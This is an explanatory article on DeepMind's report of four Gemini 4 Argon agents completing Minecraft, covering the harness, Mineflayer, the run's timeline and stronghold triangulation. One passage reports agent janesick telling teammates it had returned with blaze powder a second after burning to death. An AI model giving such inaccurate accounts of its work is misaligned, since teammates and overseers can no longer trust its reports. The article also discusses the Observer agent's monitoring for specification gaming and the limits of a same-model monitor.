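# Google DeepMind's four Gemini 4 Argon agents and the 27-hour completion of Minecraft

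## What it takes to finish Minecraft, and what DeepMind reported

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that four AI agents had finished the video game Minecraft with no human input during the run. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result before choosing the next. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe the run in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They gave four copies of one general-purpose coding agent a character each in a shared world and a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The four players, named janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame, started with nothing on Easy difficulty, in a randomly generated world that nobody had scouted. The dragon died 27 hours and 14 minutes after the players' first program ran, by which time they had died 605 times.

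### The rules of survival

Minecraft was fully released in 2011 and has sold more than 425 million copies, more than any other video game. Its worlds are made of one-metre cubes of materials such as dirt, stone, wood, ore, water and lava. Players can break most of these blocks and place them elsewhere, and much of the play is building. The game generates each world from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same terrain. Players on a known seed can therefore look up where things are, while players on a random seed have to find them. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, keep separate records for the two cases. The records are 1 minute 29 seconds on a chosen seed and 6 minutes 39 seconds on a random one.

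DeepMind ran the game in survival mode, in which characters can die. A character has 20 health points, loses them to monsters, falls, fire, lava, drowning and hunger, and regains them slowly if it eats well. Monsters appear in dark places and at night, which comes often because a full day in the game lasts only 20 minutes of real time. The run spanned about 81 of these days. Players get most useful items by crafting, which means combining raw materials according to fixed recipes. Better materials make better tools, and some blocks yield nothing when mined with a tool that is too weak.

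A character that dies drops what it was carrying and comes back to life at the bed it last slept in, or at the world's starting point if it has no bed. The dropped items vanish after five minutes. The rest of the world, including chests and their contents, buildings, bridges and open portals, stays as it was. A team can therefore die hundreds of times and still win, though it loses equipment and time with each death. DeepMind's result does not apply to Minecraft's Hardcore mode, in which a character that dies cannot come back.

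Minecraft has four difficulty levels: Peaceful, Easy, Normal and Hard. On Easy, monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger cannot kill. Minecraft Bedrock Wiki's *Ender Dragon* puts the dragon's damage at six health points on Easy, ten on Normal and fifteen on Hard, though these figures are for Bedrock, the sister edition of the Java Edition that DeepMind used. At those values, a character with full health and no armour would die on the fourth blow on Easy and on the second on Normal or Hard. Easy is the lowest level on which the ordinary route through the game is open, because Peaceful removes the monsters, one of which supplies an ingredient needed to reach the dragon. wiki.ronlab.site's *Tutorial:Complete main adventure* warns that finishing the game on Peaceful is extremely difficult for that reason.

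Minecraft sets no compulsory task, and people play the same world for years, but it does have something close to an ending. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, a news report for Gizmodo, wrote that he had hardly been aware that anyone could "beat" the game. When the dragon dies, an exit portal opens, and a character who steps into it sets off the closing credits and a long poem, the only narrative text in the game. The character then returns to the starting world and can carry on indefinitely. Players count the game as complete when the dragon dies, as wiki.ronlab.site also notes, and DeepMind made the dragon's death the sole criterion of success in its instructions. Speedrunners stop the clock only when the character enters the portal, moments later.

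### From bare hands to the dragon

Killing the dragon is hard for a machine mostly because it takes a long series of stages. The stages span the game's three dimensions, and almost all of them depend on something obtained in an earlier one.

The game begins in the Overworld, the ordinary landscape of forests, hills and caves. Players can gather wood with their bare hands, but not stone, so they first collect wood to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. With that pickaxe they mine stone to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe. They need at least a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, which they smelt into metal in the furnace.

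Iron goes into the tools and into two items needed for the next stage: a bucket, which can carry water and lava, and a flint and steel, which lights fires. The flint and steel is made from one piece of iron and one flint, usually dug out of gravel. To enter the second dimension, the Nether, players must build an upright frame of at least ten obsidian blocks and set it alight. Obsidian is a black rock that forms where water meets a source of lava. Mining it takes a diamond pickaxe, but players without one can use a bucket to pour lava where each block should stand, then add water to turn it into obsidian.

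A character has to go to the Nether, an underworld made up largely of lava, to get blaze rods. The rods come from blazes, fire-throwing monsters that live only in Nether fortresses, so the character must first find a fortress, which may be far from the portal. The other ingredient, the ender pearl, drops from Endermen, tall teleporting creatures that roam all three dimensions. Beebom's *How to Beat Minecraft*, a guide for human players, lists two further sources: trading with cleric villagers and bartering with piglins, the pig-like inhabitants of the Nether. Because pearls do not require a fortress, this is one of the few points where a team can collect both ingredients at once.

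A blaze rod breaks down into two portions of blaze powder, and one portion combined with one pearl makes an Eye of Ender. A thrown eye flies toward the nearest stronghold, an underground structure in the Overworld, and then usually drops to the ground and can be picked up, though some shatter. The stronghold contains the portal to the third dimension, which opens only when its frame holds twelve eyes. Making twelve takes twelve pearls and six rods, and players need a few more eyes for throwing. Digital Trends explains in its guide to the fight that players can't build this portal wherever they like, as they can a Nether portal. They have to find it and bring everything needed to open it.

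The portal leads to the End, a group of islands over a bottomless void. Minecraft Wiki's *The End* says a character can leave only by dying or by defeating the dragon, so a badly equipped character can't go back for more equipment without dying. The dragon has 200 health points, ten times a character's. It circles above ten obsidian towers, each topped with a crystal that heals it. Hitting a crystal destroys it, but the towers are high and iron bars enclose some of the crystals. The game doesn't require players to destroy the crystals first, and expert speedrunners can kill the dragon in one burst of damage while crystals are still standing. A weaker attacker must destroy them first, because they heal the dragon faster than the attacker can damage it.

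### Where the 27 hours went

Faldor and colleagues divide finishing the game into thirteen steps and give the time at which the first of the four agents reached each one. The third column, calculated from those times, shows the time between each step and the previous one.

| Step | First reached (hours:minutes) | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0:06 | 0:06 |
| Iron tools | 0:14 | 0:08 |
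| Bucket | 0:14 | under a minute |
| Flint and steel | 1:04 | 0:50 |
| Nether portal | 1:42 | 0:38 |
| Nether fortress | 2:57 | 1:15 |
| Ender pearls | 3:06 | 0:09 |
| Blaze rods | 4:17 | 1:11 |
| Eyes of Ender | 10:43 | 6:26 |
| Stronghold | 13:17 | 2:34 |
| The End | 13:33 | 0:16 |
| Tenth crystal destroyed | 26:34 | 13:01 |
| Ender Dragon defeated | 27:14 | 0:40 |

The first player entered the End about halfway through the run, with 13 hours and 41 minutes of the 27 hours and 14 minutes remaining. The team destroyed the last of the crystals that heal the dragon about 13 hours later and finished the run about forty minutes after that.

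The other long gap, almost six and a half hours, lies between the first blaze rods and the first Eyes of Ender, which take only two ingredients to craft. The players already had ender pearls when they got the rods, but they lacked a way to get the blaze powder out of the Nether without losing it. Together the two gaps account for about seventy per cent of the run, while the first eight steps, from nothing to blaze rods, take less than a sixth.

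The table makes the team's progress look faster than it was, because each time marks when one player first reached a milestone, which could be well before the team had enough of an item. The first pearls came just after the third hour, for example, but the shared chest did not hold fifteen until five and a half hours. The total time includes about 20 minutes when play stopped for six restarts of the game server.

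By human standards, 27 hours is neither fast nor extremely slow. Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours for Minecraft's main story from HowLongToBeat, a website that collects playing times. The four agents finished sooner, but their combined playing time was about 109 hours. People who take 45 hours also presumably spend some of that time on things other than reaching the dragon. The speedrun record is under seven minutes, which shows how quickly a player can finish with no mistakes and some luck with the terrain.

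### The model behind the players

All four players ran on Gemini 4 Argon, as did a fifth agent, the Observer, which followed the run and reported on it without playing. Argon is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to read and write text. It handles text in units called tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and customers pay by the token. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists launch prices that are five times as high for each token written as for each token read. At those prices, the four players' tokens up to the win cost about $520.

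Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on Google's blog on 30 September 2026 as a system for coding, office work in large companies and defence against cyberattacks. Google released it on 13 October, two days before the date of the Minecraft paper. In the release post, Kavukcuoglu called it Google's "latest frontier model", the industry's term for a model at the leading edge of capability. Argon was the first Gemini 4 model, as Moon (2026) reported in *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Google's smaller Flash models still belonged to the Gemini 3 series, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes one of them as the company's "workhorse", meant for everyday, high-volume use. Argon ranked above the Flash models. Developers could build on it from the day of release, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) offered it to paying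 subscribers as well.

Argon was not built for Minecraft, but it started the run with extensive knowledge of the game. Its training data covered both Minecraft and Mineflayer, the open-source JavaScript library the agents used to control their characters. Faldor and colleagues list this as a limitation of the result. The agents did not have to discover, for example, that reaching the dragon requires blaze rods, but they still had to obtain the rods and keep them by writing programs, without any images of the game world.

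## What the agents were given and how they played

The agents played by writing short JavaScript programs, running them on the game server and reading the text that came back. They never saw an image of the game or pressed a key. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its observations, tools, instructions and memory. It can do much of a player's work, so how much credit Gemini 4 Argon deserves for the win depends on what DeepMind put into this one.

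### One program at a time

Faldor and colleagues describe a program that walks to a set of coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent writes the code on its own machine and passes it to a command-line client, a small tool that it operates by typing text. The client sends the code to the game server, where a Mineflayer bot controls the agent's character as it walks, digs and picks up the ore. The client waits until the program finishes, then prints whatever the code logged and returned, such as the character's position, health and inventory, the ore it found, or an error. The agent reads this text, decides what to do next and writes another program.

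The client waits for each program only up to a time limit, which the agent can set and which defaults to 60 seconds. Without a limit, a character stuck against a wall could hold up its agent indefinitely.

Minecraft kept running while the agents thought. Each player had a program running only about 40 per cent of the time and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing code. In those gaps the character stood where the last program had left it, protected only by any code still running in the background, such as a loop that kept it afloat in water. Even during a program, news of an attack normally reached the model only when the output came back, so a character could flee a monster only if the program already included code for doing so.

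Every program started with the bot and a preloaded route-finding plugin, but no other helper code. Programs could load the installed Mineflayer packages and the modules built into Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, but they could not start other processes or write files. They could leave values and code in the server's working memory for later programs to use, and the players built up their own tools this way.

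Players talked to one another through the game's chat, and messages appeared in the output of each player's next program. A warning could therefore reach a teammate too late if they were in the middle of a long task.

### Tools, memory and instructions

The players and the Observer were five copies of the same coding agent, which DeepMind also uses for software work. Each copy ran on its own cloud machine with the same tools it has for that work: a shell for running commands, a file editor, web search and a code workspace with version control.

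Each agent also had a lasting memory, with a private part and a part the whole team could read and add to. The agents needed this memory because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context, and a day of play produces far more than that. When the context grew too long, the agent compacted it into a shorter version, losing detail. DeepMind instructed the agents to save anything they would need afterward, including unfinished work and next steps.

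Most of the instructions were general ones that DeepMind uses in every environment. DeepMind told the players to look before acting and check the result afterwards, to try new tools on short tasks before relying on them, and to keep working while background jobs ran. It also told them to be honest about what they had done, and to pursue the objective without exploiting flaws in the environment or in how DeepMind judged success.

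A short description of the environment covered how to run code, how the chat worked, where the server recorded the game and where to find Mineflayer's documentation. A brief note listed the other members of the team.

DeepMind gave the agents only one paragraph of instructions about what to do in the game. DeepMind set the goal of killing the dragon, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the agents to choose their own strategy, route and roles.

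In its general instructions, DeepMind told the players to build and improve their own tools when acting by hand was too slow or unreliable, and to write down lessons so that no obstacle would hold them up twice. These instructions help explain why the players wrote reusable code and kept notes, but as Faldor and colleagues point out, the players decided for themselves what to build and record.

### Whether the players searched the web

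The players' use of web search is less clear. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the programs the players ran in the game, including 56 after the win, made a network request or referred to a web source. Neither the players' chat nor the Observer's report mentions a web source.

The finding about the programs is informative because Node.js has built-in modules that can fetch web pages, and Faldor and colleagues mention no restriction on using them. But the search tool was on each agent's own machine, outside the game. A player could have used it to find a Minecraft guide and then written its next program based on the guide, without leaving any sign of this in the program. The chat would reveal a search only if the player mentioned it.

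The Observer didn't report any searching, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because its job was to report cheating and invented results, and none of the instructions that Faldor and colleagues describe forbade searching. The evidence rules out programs that fetched help from the web as they ran. It doesn't show whether players looked things up between programs, and Faldor and colleagues give no count of searches.

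Searching would probably have helped less than one might expect, because no guide could have mapped a newly generated world and Argon already knew the general facts that guides contain. A search might have been more useful for fixing a bug in a program or working around one in Mineflayer.

### The Observer and the evidence for the win

The Observer's main duty was to check the players' claims against the record before repeating them. DeepMind also told it to report fabricated results and specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a goal by exploiting a flaw in the task or its evaluation. For example, a player might trigger the sign of victory without fighting the dragon.

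The Observer was to leave the game unchanged. It could step in if the environment failed, such as when a tool broke or the agents reached a usage limit, but it was not to interfere with the players' strategy. During the run it published a live report with a progress summary, a log of events it had verified and a list of technical problems. It flagged no specification gaming, and it never entered the game or ran a program there.

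Faldor and colleagues call the Observer an independent witness. It took no part in the game, but it ran on the same model as the players. If Argon tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the Observer would probably overlook it too, so checks by people matter.

Faldor and colleagues describe those checks slightly inconsistently. Their account of the monitoring says that the Observer and their "manual reviews of the logs" found no safety incidents. In a later passage on responsible development, they write that neither the Observer nor their manual review of "a sample of the logs" found any cheating or specification gaming. The later wording is more specific, so it is safer to assume that people examined only part of the logs.

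Researchers could also follow the run on a live dashboard and pause or stop it at any time. Faldor and colleagues report that they had no reason to intervene.

The win can be checked in the server log without relying on the Observer's judgement. When a player kills the dragon, Minecraft grants an advancement (an achievement) called Free the End. The log shows bulicame receiving it at the moment DeepMind counts as the end of the run. The server writes that line when the game's conditions are met, regardless of what the players say in the chat.

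Someone with the right permissions could produce the same line with a server command, but DeepMind had disabled cheat commands, and none of the recorded programs used one. The programs also could not write files, so they could not directly edit the log or the saved world. DeepMind kept every program with its output, every chat message and the full server log, so a reader can trace how the players reached the dragon as well as confirm that they killed it.

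### What Mineflayer supplies

The harness contained no Minecraft strategy, but Mineflayer gave the players information and abilities that people playing at a screen do not have. Mineflayer's documentation describes a function that searches for a type of block around the character and returns the exact coordinates of each match, nearest first. It searches up to 16 blocks away by default. A separate function checks whether the character can see a block.

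The search can find iron inside solid rock because the server sends the full contents of the surrounding terrain. The normal game draws only the surfaces in view. A sphere with a radius of 16 blocks contains about 17,000 blocks. A person looking for iron in it would have to explore caves or dig tunnels, while a program can get the answer from a single call. The library's introduction, PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, advertises that finding any block takes milliseconds.

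Mineflayer also gives the exact positions of nearby creatures and lists the items the character can craft from what it is carrying. A program can attack a creature by naming it as the target, without having to keep a crosshair on it. In the End, the agents could read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, while a person has to judge the phase from how the dragon flies.

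The route-finding plugin also makes walking easier. It uses A*, a standard method that searches for the best path by estimating how far each option still is from the goal. According to its documentation, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, the plugin can dig through obstacles, place blocks to climb or cross gaps, swim, jump and recalculate the path when the terrain changes. It can also avoid types of creature that the programmer lists.

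The plugin cannot use ladders, and its feature for opening fence gates is unreliable and off by default. It also does not assess whether a trip is worth making or whether the character has enough food and armour to survive it.

Faldor and colleagues write that the agents used only the standard Mineflayer library, without other game-specific tools written by humans. They count the route-finding plugin as part of the library, but PrismarineJS lists it as a third-party addition. It is more accurate to say that the agents had two ready-made Minecraft tools, both free to anyone, and that DeepMind wrote nothing extra for them.

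The interface handled most of the work of seeing and moving, and left the planning, programming and teamwork to the agents. Mineflayer can look up the recipe for an Eye of Ender, which requires blaze powder and an ender pearl, but the agents had to plan how to find a Nether fortress, kill blazes there and bring the powder home. They also had to decide when to retreat, what to store in a chest and which of the four should carry the only set of eyes. They had to make these decisions in code, and recover when the code or the decision was bad.

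### Play from the screen

Agents that play as people do show more clearly how much work the interface saved. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), from another group at Google DeepMind, describes an agent that receives video of the game and responds with key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The agent can use 96 keys and gets no hidden information from the game.

SIMA 2 is based on a small Gemini model, Flash-Lite, because a larger one would have been too slow to control a character in real time. The SIMA Team trained it mostly on recordings of people playing a range of 3D games. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that succeeds as a model practises tasks.

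The team left Minecraft out of SIMA 2's training so that they could use it as a test. They took 50 categories of combat, gathering and crafting tasks from MineDojo, a collection of Minecraft challenges for AI. SIMA 2's predecessor completed tasks in only two categories, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26, including gathering coal, cobblestone and logs and fighting zombies and skeletons. A player who sets out to kill the dragon does most of these things in the first hour.

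The tasks were also difficult for people. The SIMA Team recruited players who had experience of video games but not Minecraft, gave them written instructions on the controls and rules, and recorded their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. They succeeded about 19 per cent of the time. We can't tell from this whether SIMA 2 did better or worse than the beginners, because its score of 26 is a count of categories rather than a success rate.

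The SIMA Team also tested Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay in the ten environments used to train SIMA 2. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 per cent of the tasks and the larger Pro model at 7.0 per cent, even after the team had put considerable work into the instructions. The models could reason about text and images but had great difficulty turning what they saw into useful key presses.

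A coding agent like the one DeepMind used in Minecraft avoids this weakness because it is best at writing programs. According to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, an agent playing from the screen image needs more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions to obtain diamonds, which come long before the end of the game. The four players completed the whole route with 2,783 programs, since one program can contain a long series of actions.

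Gemini's low scores date from 2025, and general models have since become better at playing from images. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic reported that its model Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness that relied on screenshots. But Pokémon's battles are turn-based, so finishing the game doesn't show that a model can react to Minecraft's monsters in real time. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called real-time play from images alone "hard mode" in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Faldor and colleagues also accept that playing Minecraft from the screen, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder than playing it through Mineflayer.

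### What Argon already knew

Argon's other large advantage was its knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer from training data. PrismarineJS offers a Mineflayer tutorial, a full reference and worked examples of bots that dig, open chests and navigate to a location, and hundreds of other projects use the library. A model trained on such material starts with a good idea of how to write the code.

Faldor and colleagues therefore present the run as a test of whether a general-purpose coding agent can turn such knowledge into working programs and teamwork over more than a day, not as evidence that the agent could master a game it had never encountered.

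The agents still had trouble using knowledge from the model's training data. After the first player arrived in the End, about seven and a half hours passed before auratian pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon's health, which is basic advice in guides to the fight. The agents may have failed to recall this earlier, or recalled it without acting on it.

A single run in such a familiar game cannot show how much Argon remembered and how much it worked out during play. The SIMA Team dealt with a similar problem by also testing SIMA 2 in ASKA, a Viking survival game that had been available only since June 2024, so it was also new to the underlying Gemini model. A comparable test for the Minecraft agents would use a modified game with different recipes or a different final boss, so that some of what Argon had learned would be wrong and the agents would have to discover the changes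 themselves.

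## The first eleven hours: from bare hands to Eyes of Ender

The players got through the early game quickly because they worked on several things at once. After dividing up the work in the chat, gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, bulicame went underground for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the way into the Nether. The team got the flint and steel for lighting the portal 50 minutes after the iron tools. Finding flint probably caused the delay, since they already had iron and a block of gravel drops flint only about 10% of the time.

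### A portal in the village

Obsidian requires lava, and players often have to go deep underground to find enough of it. This team was lucky to find it in a village, one of the small settlements of houses and farms that the game generates. Faldor and colleagues report that auratian found 55 blocks of lava there, far more than a portal frame needs. The team set up its first base there while gyldenia collected bread, flint and buckets.

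At 1 hour 42 minutes janesick placed the last block of obsidian in the portal, and two seconds later auratian lit the frame. That is very little time for an agent to read one program's output and write the next, so auratian probably already had a program running that was waiting for the frame to be complete or repeatedly trying to light it.

In less than two hours, the team had iron tools, diamonds and a way into the second dimension. According to Scientific American, expert human players take 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, and novices take longer. bulicame found the team's diamonds at some point in those two hours, so it may have been as fast as an expert or taken several times as long.

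An AI agent described in *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023) had also built a portal three years earlier. This part of the game suits a model trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, because the recipes are fixed, many guides explain them, and the materials lie close to the starting point in most worlds. Mistakes are also easy to recover from. A character that dies in the first hour loses a few tools that it can replace in minutes, and it comes back to life near where it was working.

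### Letting the Endermen come

Beyond the portal, the team split up again to collect the two ingredients of an Eye of Ender. While janesick looked for blazes, the other three players hunted Endermen for their pearls in a warped forest, a region of blue-green fungus where Endermen are almost the only monsters.

Endermen are hard to hunt. They have 40 health points, twice as many as a character, and can teleport away in the middle of a fight. They normally leave characters alone, but if a character looks one in the face, it teleports toward the character and attacks.

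The players gyldenia, auratian and bulicame used this reaction against the Endermen by building shelters in the forest with ceilings two blocks high. A character is slightly less than two blocks tall and can stand upright inside, but an Enderman is nearly three blocks tall and can't get in. When the player looks out at an Enderman, it teleports over and gets stuck outside. If the character stands far enough back under the roof, the Enderman can't hit the character, who can still reach its legs with a sword.

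The design needs an opening because an Enderman reacts only to a character that has a clear view of it. The agents could aim their view at an Enderman more easily than a person at a screen could, because a program can turn the character's head straight toward the position Mineflayer reports.

The shelters also protected the characters while their agents were thinking. In a forest full of Endermen, a character that stood still in the open could easily die before its next program began. Inside a shelter, the walls and low ceiling protected it even when no program was running.

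Human players have used low ceilings against Endermen for years, so the idea most likely came from Argon's training data. The agents still had to recall it at the right moment, pick a suitable place, and write code to build the shelter, lure the Endermen in and collect their drops.

The method worked, though slowly. By five and a half hours the three players had put 15 pearls in a shared chest, about one every ten minutes since the first. An Enderman drops at most one pearl and often none, so the players had killed at least 15 and probably about twice as many. The pearls were enough for the End portal, with three to spare, and the team now lacked only blaze powder.

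### The fortress and the South Pillbox

By then janesick had found a Nether fortress with a blaze spawner in it. A spawner is a block that keeps producing monsters of one kind while a character is nearby. According to Minecraft Wiki, the spawner in a fortress sits on a small platform at the top of a short staircase. The team now had an endless supply of blazes at a place whose coordinates every player could look up.

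Blazes are more dangerous than Endermen because they attack from a distance. They fly, shoot fireballs that set a character alight, and are immune to fire and lava. Without a weapon enchantment that increases drops, each blaze a player kills drops at most one blaze rod, so the six rods needed for a full set of eyes take at least six kills.

The agents built another shelter beside the spawner and called it the South Pillbox, after the small fortified posts that soldiers fire from. A low roof like those in the forest would not have kept blazes out on its own, because a blaze can fit under a two-block ceiling. Solid walls stop fireballs, so the shelter gave a character somewhere to stand while its agent wrote the next program.

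The team got its first blaze rods 80 minutes after reaching the fortress. It made its first Eyes of Ender almost six and a half hours after that, although crafting one takes only a moment and doesn't require a crafting table.

### Getting the powder home

Part of the delay came from the fighting, since the players needed more rods than they had first collected and had to keep killing blazes. But Faldor and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the journey, and write that bringing blaze powder back to the Overworld took more than six hours.

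On the way back from one trip, janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of blaze powder, though a second later it told the team that it had returned with them. The lost powder was enough for all the eyes in the End portal and had taken at least six successful fights to collect.

Fire is harder to survive in the Nether than in the Overworld, where a burning character can jump into a river or empty a bucket of water at its feet. In the Nether, water evaporates as soon as a player pours it out. Easy difficulty was little help, because it doesn't reduce damage from burning or lava.

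Recovering dropped items is also harder in the Nether. Beds explode there, so a character that dies normally respawns in the Overworld. It then has five minutes to return through the portal and cross the Nether again, usually with poorer equipment, before the items vanish. A nearby teammate can pick them up sooner, but only if they have survived. *EvoCraft* (2020), which proposes Minecraft as a setting for research on artificial evolution, notes that lava destroys any dropped block that touches it. Lava also destroys almost every other item, including blaze powder.

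The team's route made such losses more likely. It included a bridge the agents had built across a lake of lava, where a character could die and lose everything it was carrying with a single wrong step. The bridge was also exposed to Ghasts, large floating monsters that spit explosive fireballs from far away. A Ghast blew a gap in the bridge, which the agents patched with basalt, a volcanic rock that withstands explosions far better than the soft red rock that makes up most of the Nether.

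Another Ghast fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items. Explosions can destroy items on the ground, so a pile that a character leaves for a teammate, or drops when it dies, may be gone long before the five minutes are up. After this loss, auratian posted a rule for the whole team in the chat, and two minutes later janesick posted the root cause and a fix.

The two messages complement each other because a rule is quick to follow, while an explanation of the cause helps a teammate recognise the same danger in situations the rule doesn't mention. The speed also mattered because three other players were working in the same dimension and could have lost their own items in the same way.

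Still, a rule in the chat worked only if each player remembered it and wrote code that followed it. There was only one run, so nobody can tell how many losses the exchange prevented.

### Why carrying was slower than crafting

Guides explain the recipes for an Eye of Ender and an iron pickaxe equally clearly, but the ingredients are in different places. The team could find iron, wood and stone near its base, while characters had to carry all the blaze powder across the Nether and might die on the way.

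If, for illustration, one trip in three succeeds, the players have to collect 36 portions of powder on average to get twelve home. Splitting the powder into smaller loads doesn't change that average, as long as each trip is equally dangerous. It makes losing everything at once less likely, but it requires more crossings. The average falls only if the trips become safer, for example through a repaired bridge or a rule that keeps items away from explosions. If two trips in three succeed, the players need to collect only 18 portions on average.

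The players' work on the route therefore counted as progress even when no powder arrived. Each new attempt started without powder, but the portal, the bridge and the South Pillbox remained after a character died, so the route was better prepared each time.

The pearls in the chest had the same protection. The players could have taken them to the fortress and crafted the eyes there, but a death on the way home would then have destroyed both ingredients. By leaving the pearls behind, they risked only the powder. Spare pearls could have replaced a few losses, but to replace more, the team would have had to return to the forest and hunt Endermen for perhaps two more hours.

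During the delay, the agents knew which ingredient was missing and where to get it, and they kept returning for it after each loss. They were much weaker at surviving a long walk through a dangerous place, which depends more on quick reactions than on knowledge of the game.

By the time the team crafted its first Eyes of Ender, the 15 pearls had been ready for more than five hours.

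## Finding the stronghold and carrying twelve eyes to it

The team now had Eyes of Ender but didn't know where to take them. According to PixelRayn's *Locating Strongholds with Triangulation and Estimating Measurement Error* (2025), a short paper for speedrunners, a Minecraft world has 128 strongholds, arranged in rings around the centre of the map. They are underground, so a character can walk over one without noticing.

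A thrown eye flies about 12 blocks toward the nearest stronghold, which reveals the direction but not the distance, and has a one in five chance of shattering. The simplest way to find a stronghold is to follow the eye and throw another every so often, but each throw risks losing an eye. janesick used two throws and geometry instead. Three minutes after the team made its first eyes, janesick had calculated a location 1.3 kilometres from the village.

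### Where two lines cross

Minecraft gives horizontal positions as two coordinates in blocks, x increasing to the east and z to the south. janesick made the first throw from the point P1 = (17.5, −164.526), and the eye flew in the direction U1 = (0.323733, −0.946149), which is north and about 19 degrees toward the east. The stronghold therefore had to lie somewhere on the line

P1 + t1·U1

where t1 is the distance from the first throw. It counts blocks because U1 has a length of one. A second throw, from a point P2 in a direction U2, gives a second line, and the stronghold should be where the two cross:

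P1 + t1·U1 = P2 + t2·U2

This stands for two equations, one for each coordinate:

x1 + t1·ux1 = x2 + t2·ux2

z1 + t1·uz1 = z2 + t2·uz2

The unknowns are the two distances, t1 and t2. The standard solution starts with the determinant, a number that depends only on the two directions:

D = uz1·ux2 − ux1·uz2

t1 = [(z2 − z1)·ux2 − (x2 − x1)·uz2] / D

If D is zero, the lines are parallel and there is no single crossing.

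janesick's lines crossed at (432, −1376), which corresponds to a t1 of about 1,280.4:

x = 17.5 + 1,280.4 × 0.323733 ≈ 432

z = −164.526 − 1,280.4 × 0.946149 ≈ −1,376

The code doesn't contain the second line's numbers because the program measured them while it was running. To see how the formula works with invented numbers, suppose janesick had walked 200 blocks due east and the next eye had flown in the direction (0.1743, −0.9847). Then D is about 0.1538, and t1 is 200 × 0.9847 / 0.1538, or about 1,280 blocks again.

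### janesick's program

A single program threw the second eye, tracked it and calculated the crossing. Faldor and colleagues print most of its code. After the throw, a loop searches Mineflayer's list of moving objects for the eye and records its position to four decimal places. It repeats this every 50 milliseconds, one step of the game's clock, and stops after 4.5 seconds or when the eye disappears.

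The printed version leaves out the step that turns these positions into a direction. The simplest way to do this is to subtract an early position from a late one and scale the result to a length of one.

The starting point and direction of the first throw appear in the program as plain numbers, so janesick must have copied them from an earlier result. A comment above the calculation gives the two equations. The code checks that the determinant, D, is larger than one millionth, then uses it to solve them. The check prevents division by zero, but it would still accept two lines whose directions differ by only a thousandth of a degree, and their calculated crossing point would be almost meaningless.

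### How a small error grows

The portal room was at (463, −1406), 31 blocks east and 30 blocks north of the crossing, or about 43 blocks away in a straight line. Janesick may have measured the angles slightly wrong, since small errors in angle become large errors in position over a long distance.

A line that is off by a tenth of a degree is about 2 blocks to the side after 1,280 blocks. The point where two lines cross can move much farther than that, because lines that meet at a narrow angle run close together for a long way. In the invented example, the lines meet at about 9 degrees, and an error of a tenth of a degree in the second throw moves the crossing by 14 blocks. If the throws had been only 50 blocks apart, the same error would have moved it by 59 blocks.

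*Active localization of multiple targets using noisy relative measurements* (2020) gives a formula from navigation that combines the two effects. In it, the uncertainty is proportional to the product of the two distances to the target divided by the sine of the angle between the lines. If the throws are a fixed distance apart, doubling the distance to the target also roughly halves the angle, so the possible error along the line roughly quadruples.

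*Trajectory Optimization in Single and Dual-UAV Bearing-Only Target Localization* (2026) finds that the best angle between two sightlines is 90 degrees for a pair of drones. This doesn't help a character on foot, who would have to walk at least as far to get that angle as to reach the stronghold. A long walk between throws can also bring the character closer to a different stronghold, so that the two eyes fly toward different targets.

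### Why the estimate was 43 blocks off

Judging by the numbers in janesick's code, the angles do not appear to have been the problem. The first line misses the portal room by about 20 blocks, so if the eye had been flying toward that room, janesick would have measured its direction wrong by almost a degree. An error that large is hard to explain because the program records the eye's position to a ten-thousandth of a block.

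The eye was flying toward a different point. Minecraft divides its world into chunks, columns of terrain 16 blocks wide and 16 long. Both coordinates of the crossing are multiples of 16 (432 is 27 × 16, and 1,376 is 86 × 16), so the crossing is the corner of a chunk, which is true of only one point in 256.

Since version 1.19, eyes of ender have pointed to the corner of the chunk that contains the stronghold's entrance staircase, according to *Eyes of Ender and "/locate structure stronghold" point to the corner*, a player's report on Mojang's Minecraft bug tracker. The report lists DeepMind's version, 1.20.4, among those affected. The staircase is four blocks east and four blocks south of that corner, and the portal is in another room of the stronghold.

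janesick's first line passes within about two centimetres of the corner after 1,280 blocks, which corresponds to an error of less than a thousandth of a degree. The triangulation was therefore almost exact, and practically all of the 43 blocks come from the layout of the stronghold. Even a perfect measurement would have missed the portal room by the same amount.

The calculation couldn't give the portal room's depth either. The room was at a height of −30, more than 90 blocks below sea level, and the team still had to dig down and find it. Mineflayer's block search could help with that.

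### What players already knew

PixelRayn writes that Minecraft players have used this method since at least 2013 and that nobody knows any longer who came up with it. The website Omni Calculator has a calculator for it and recommends throwing the two eyes a few hundred blocks apart.

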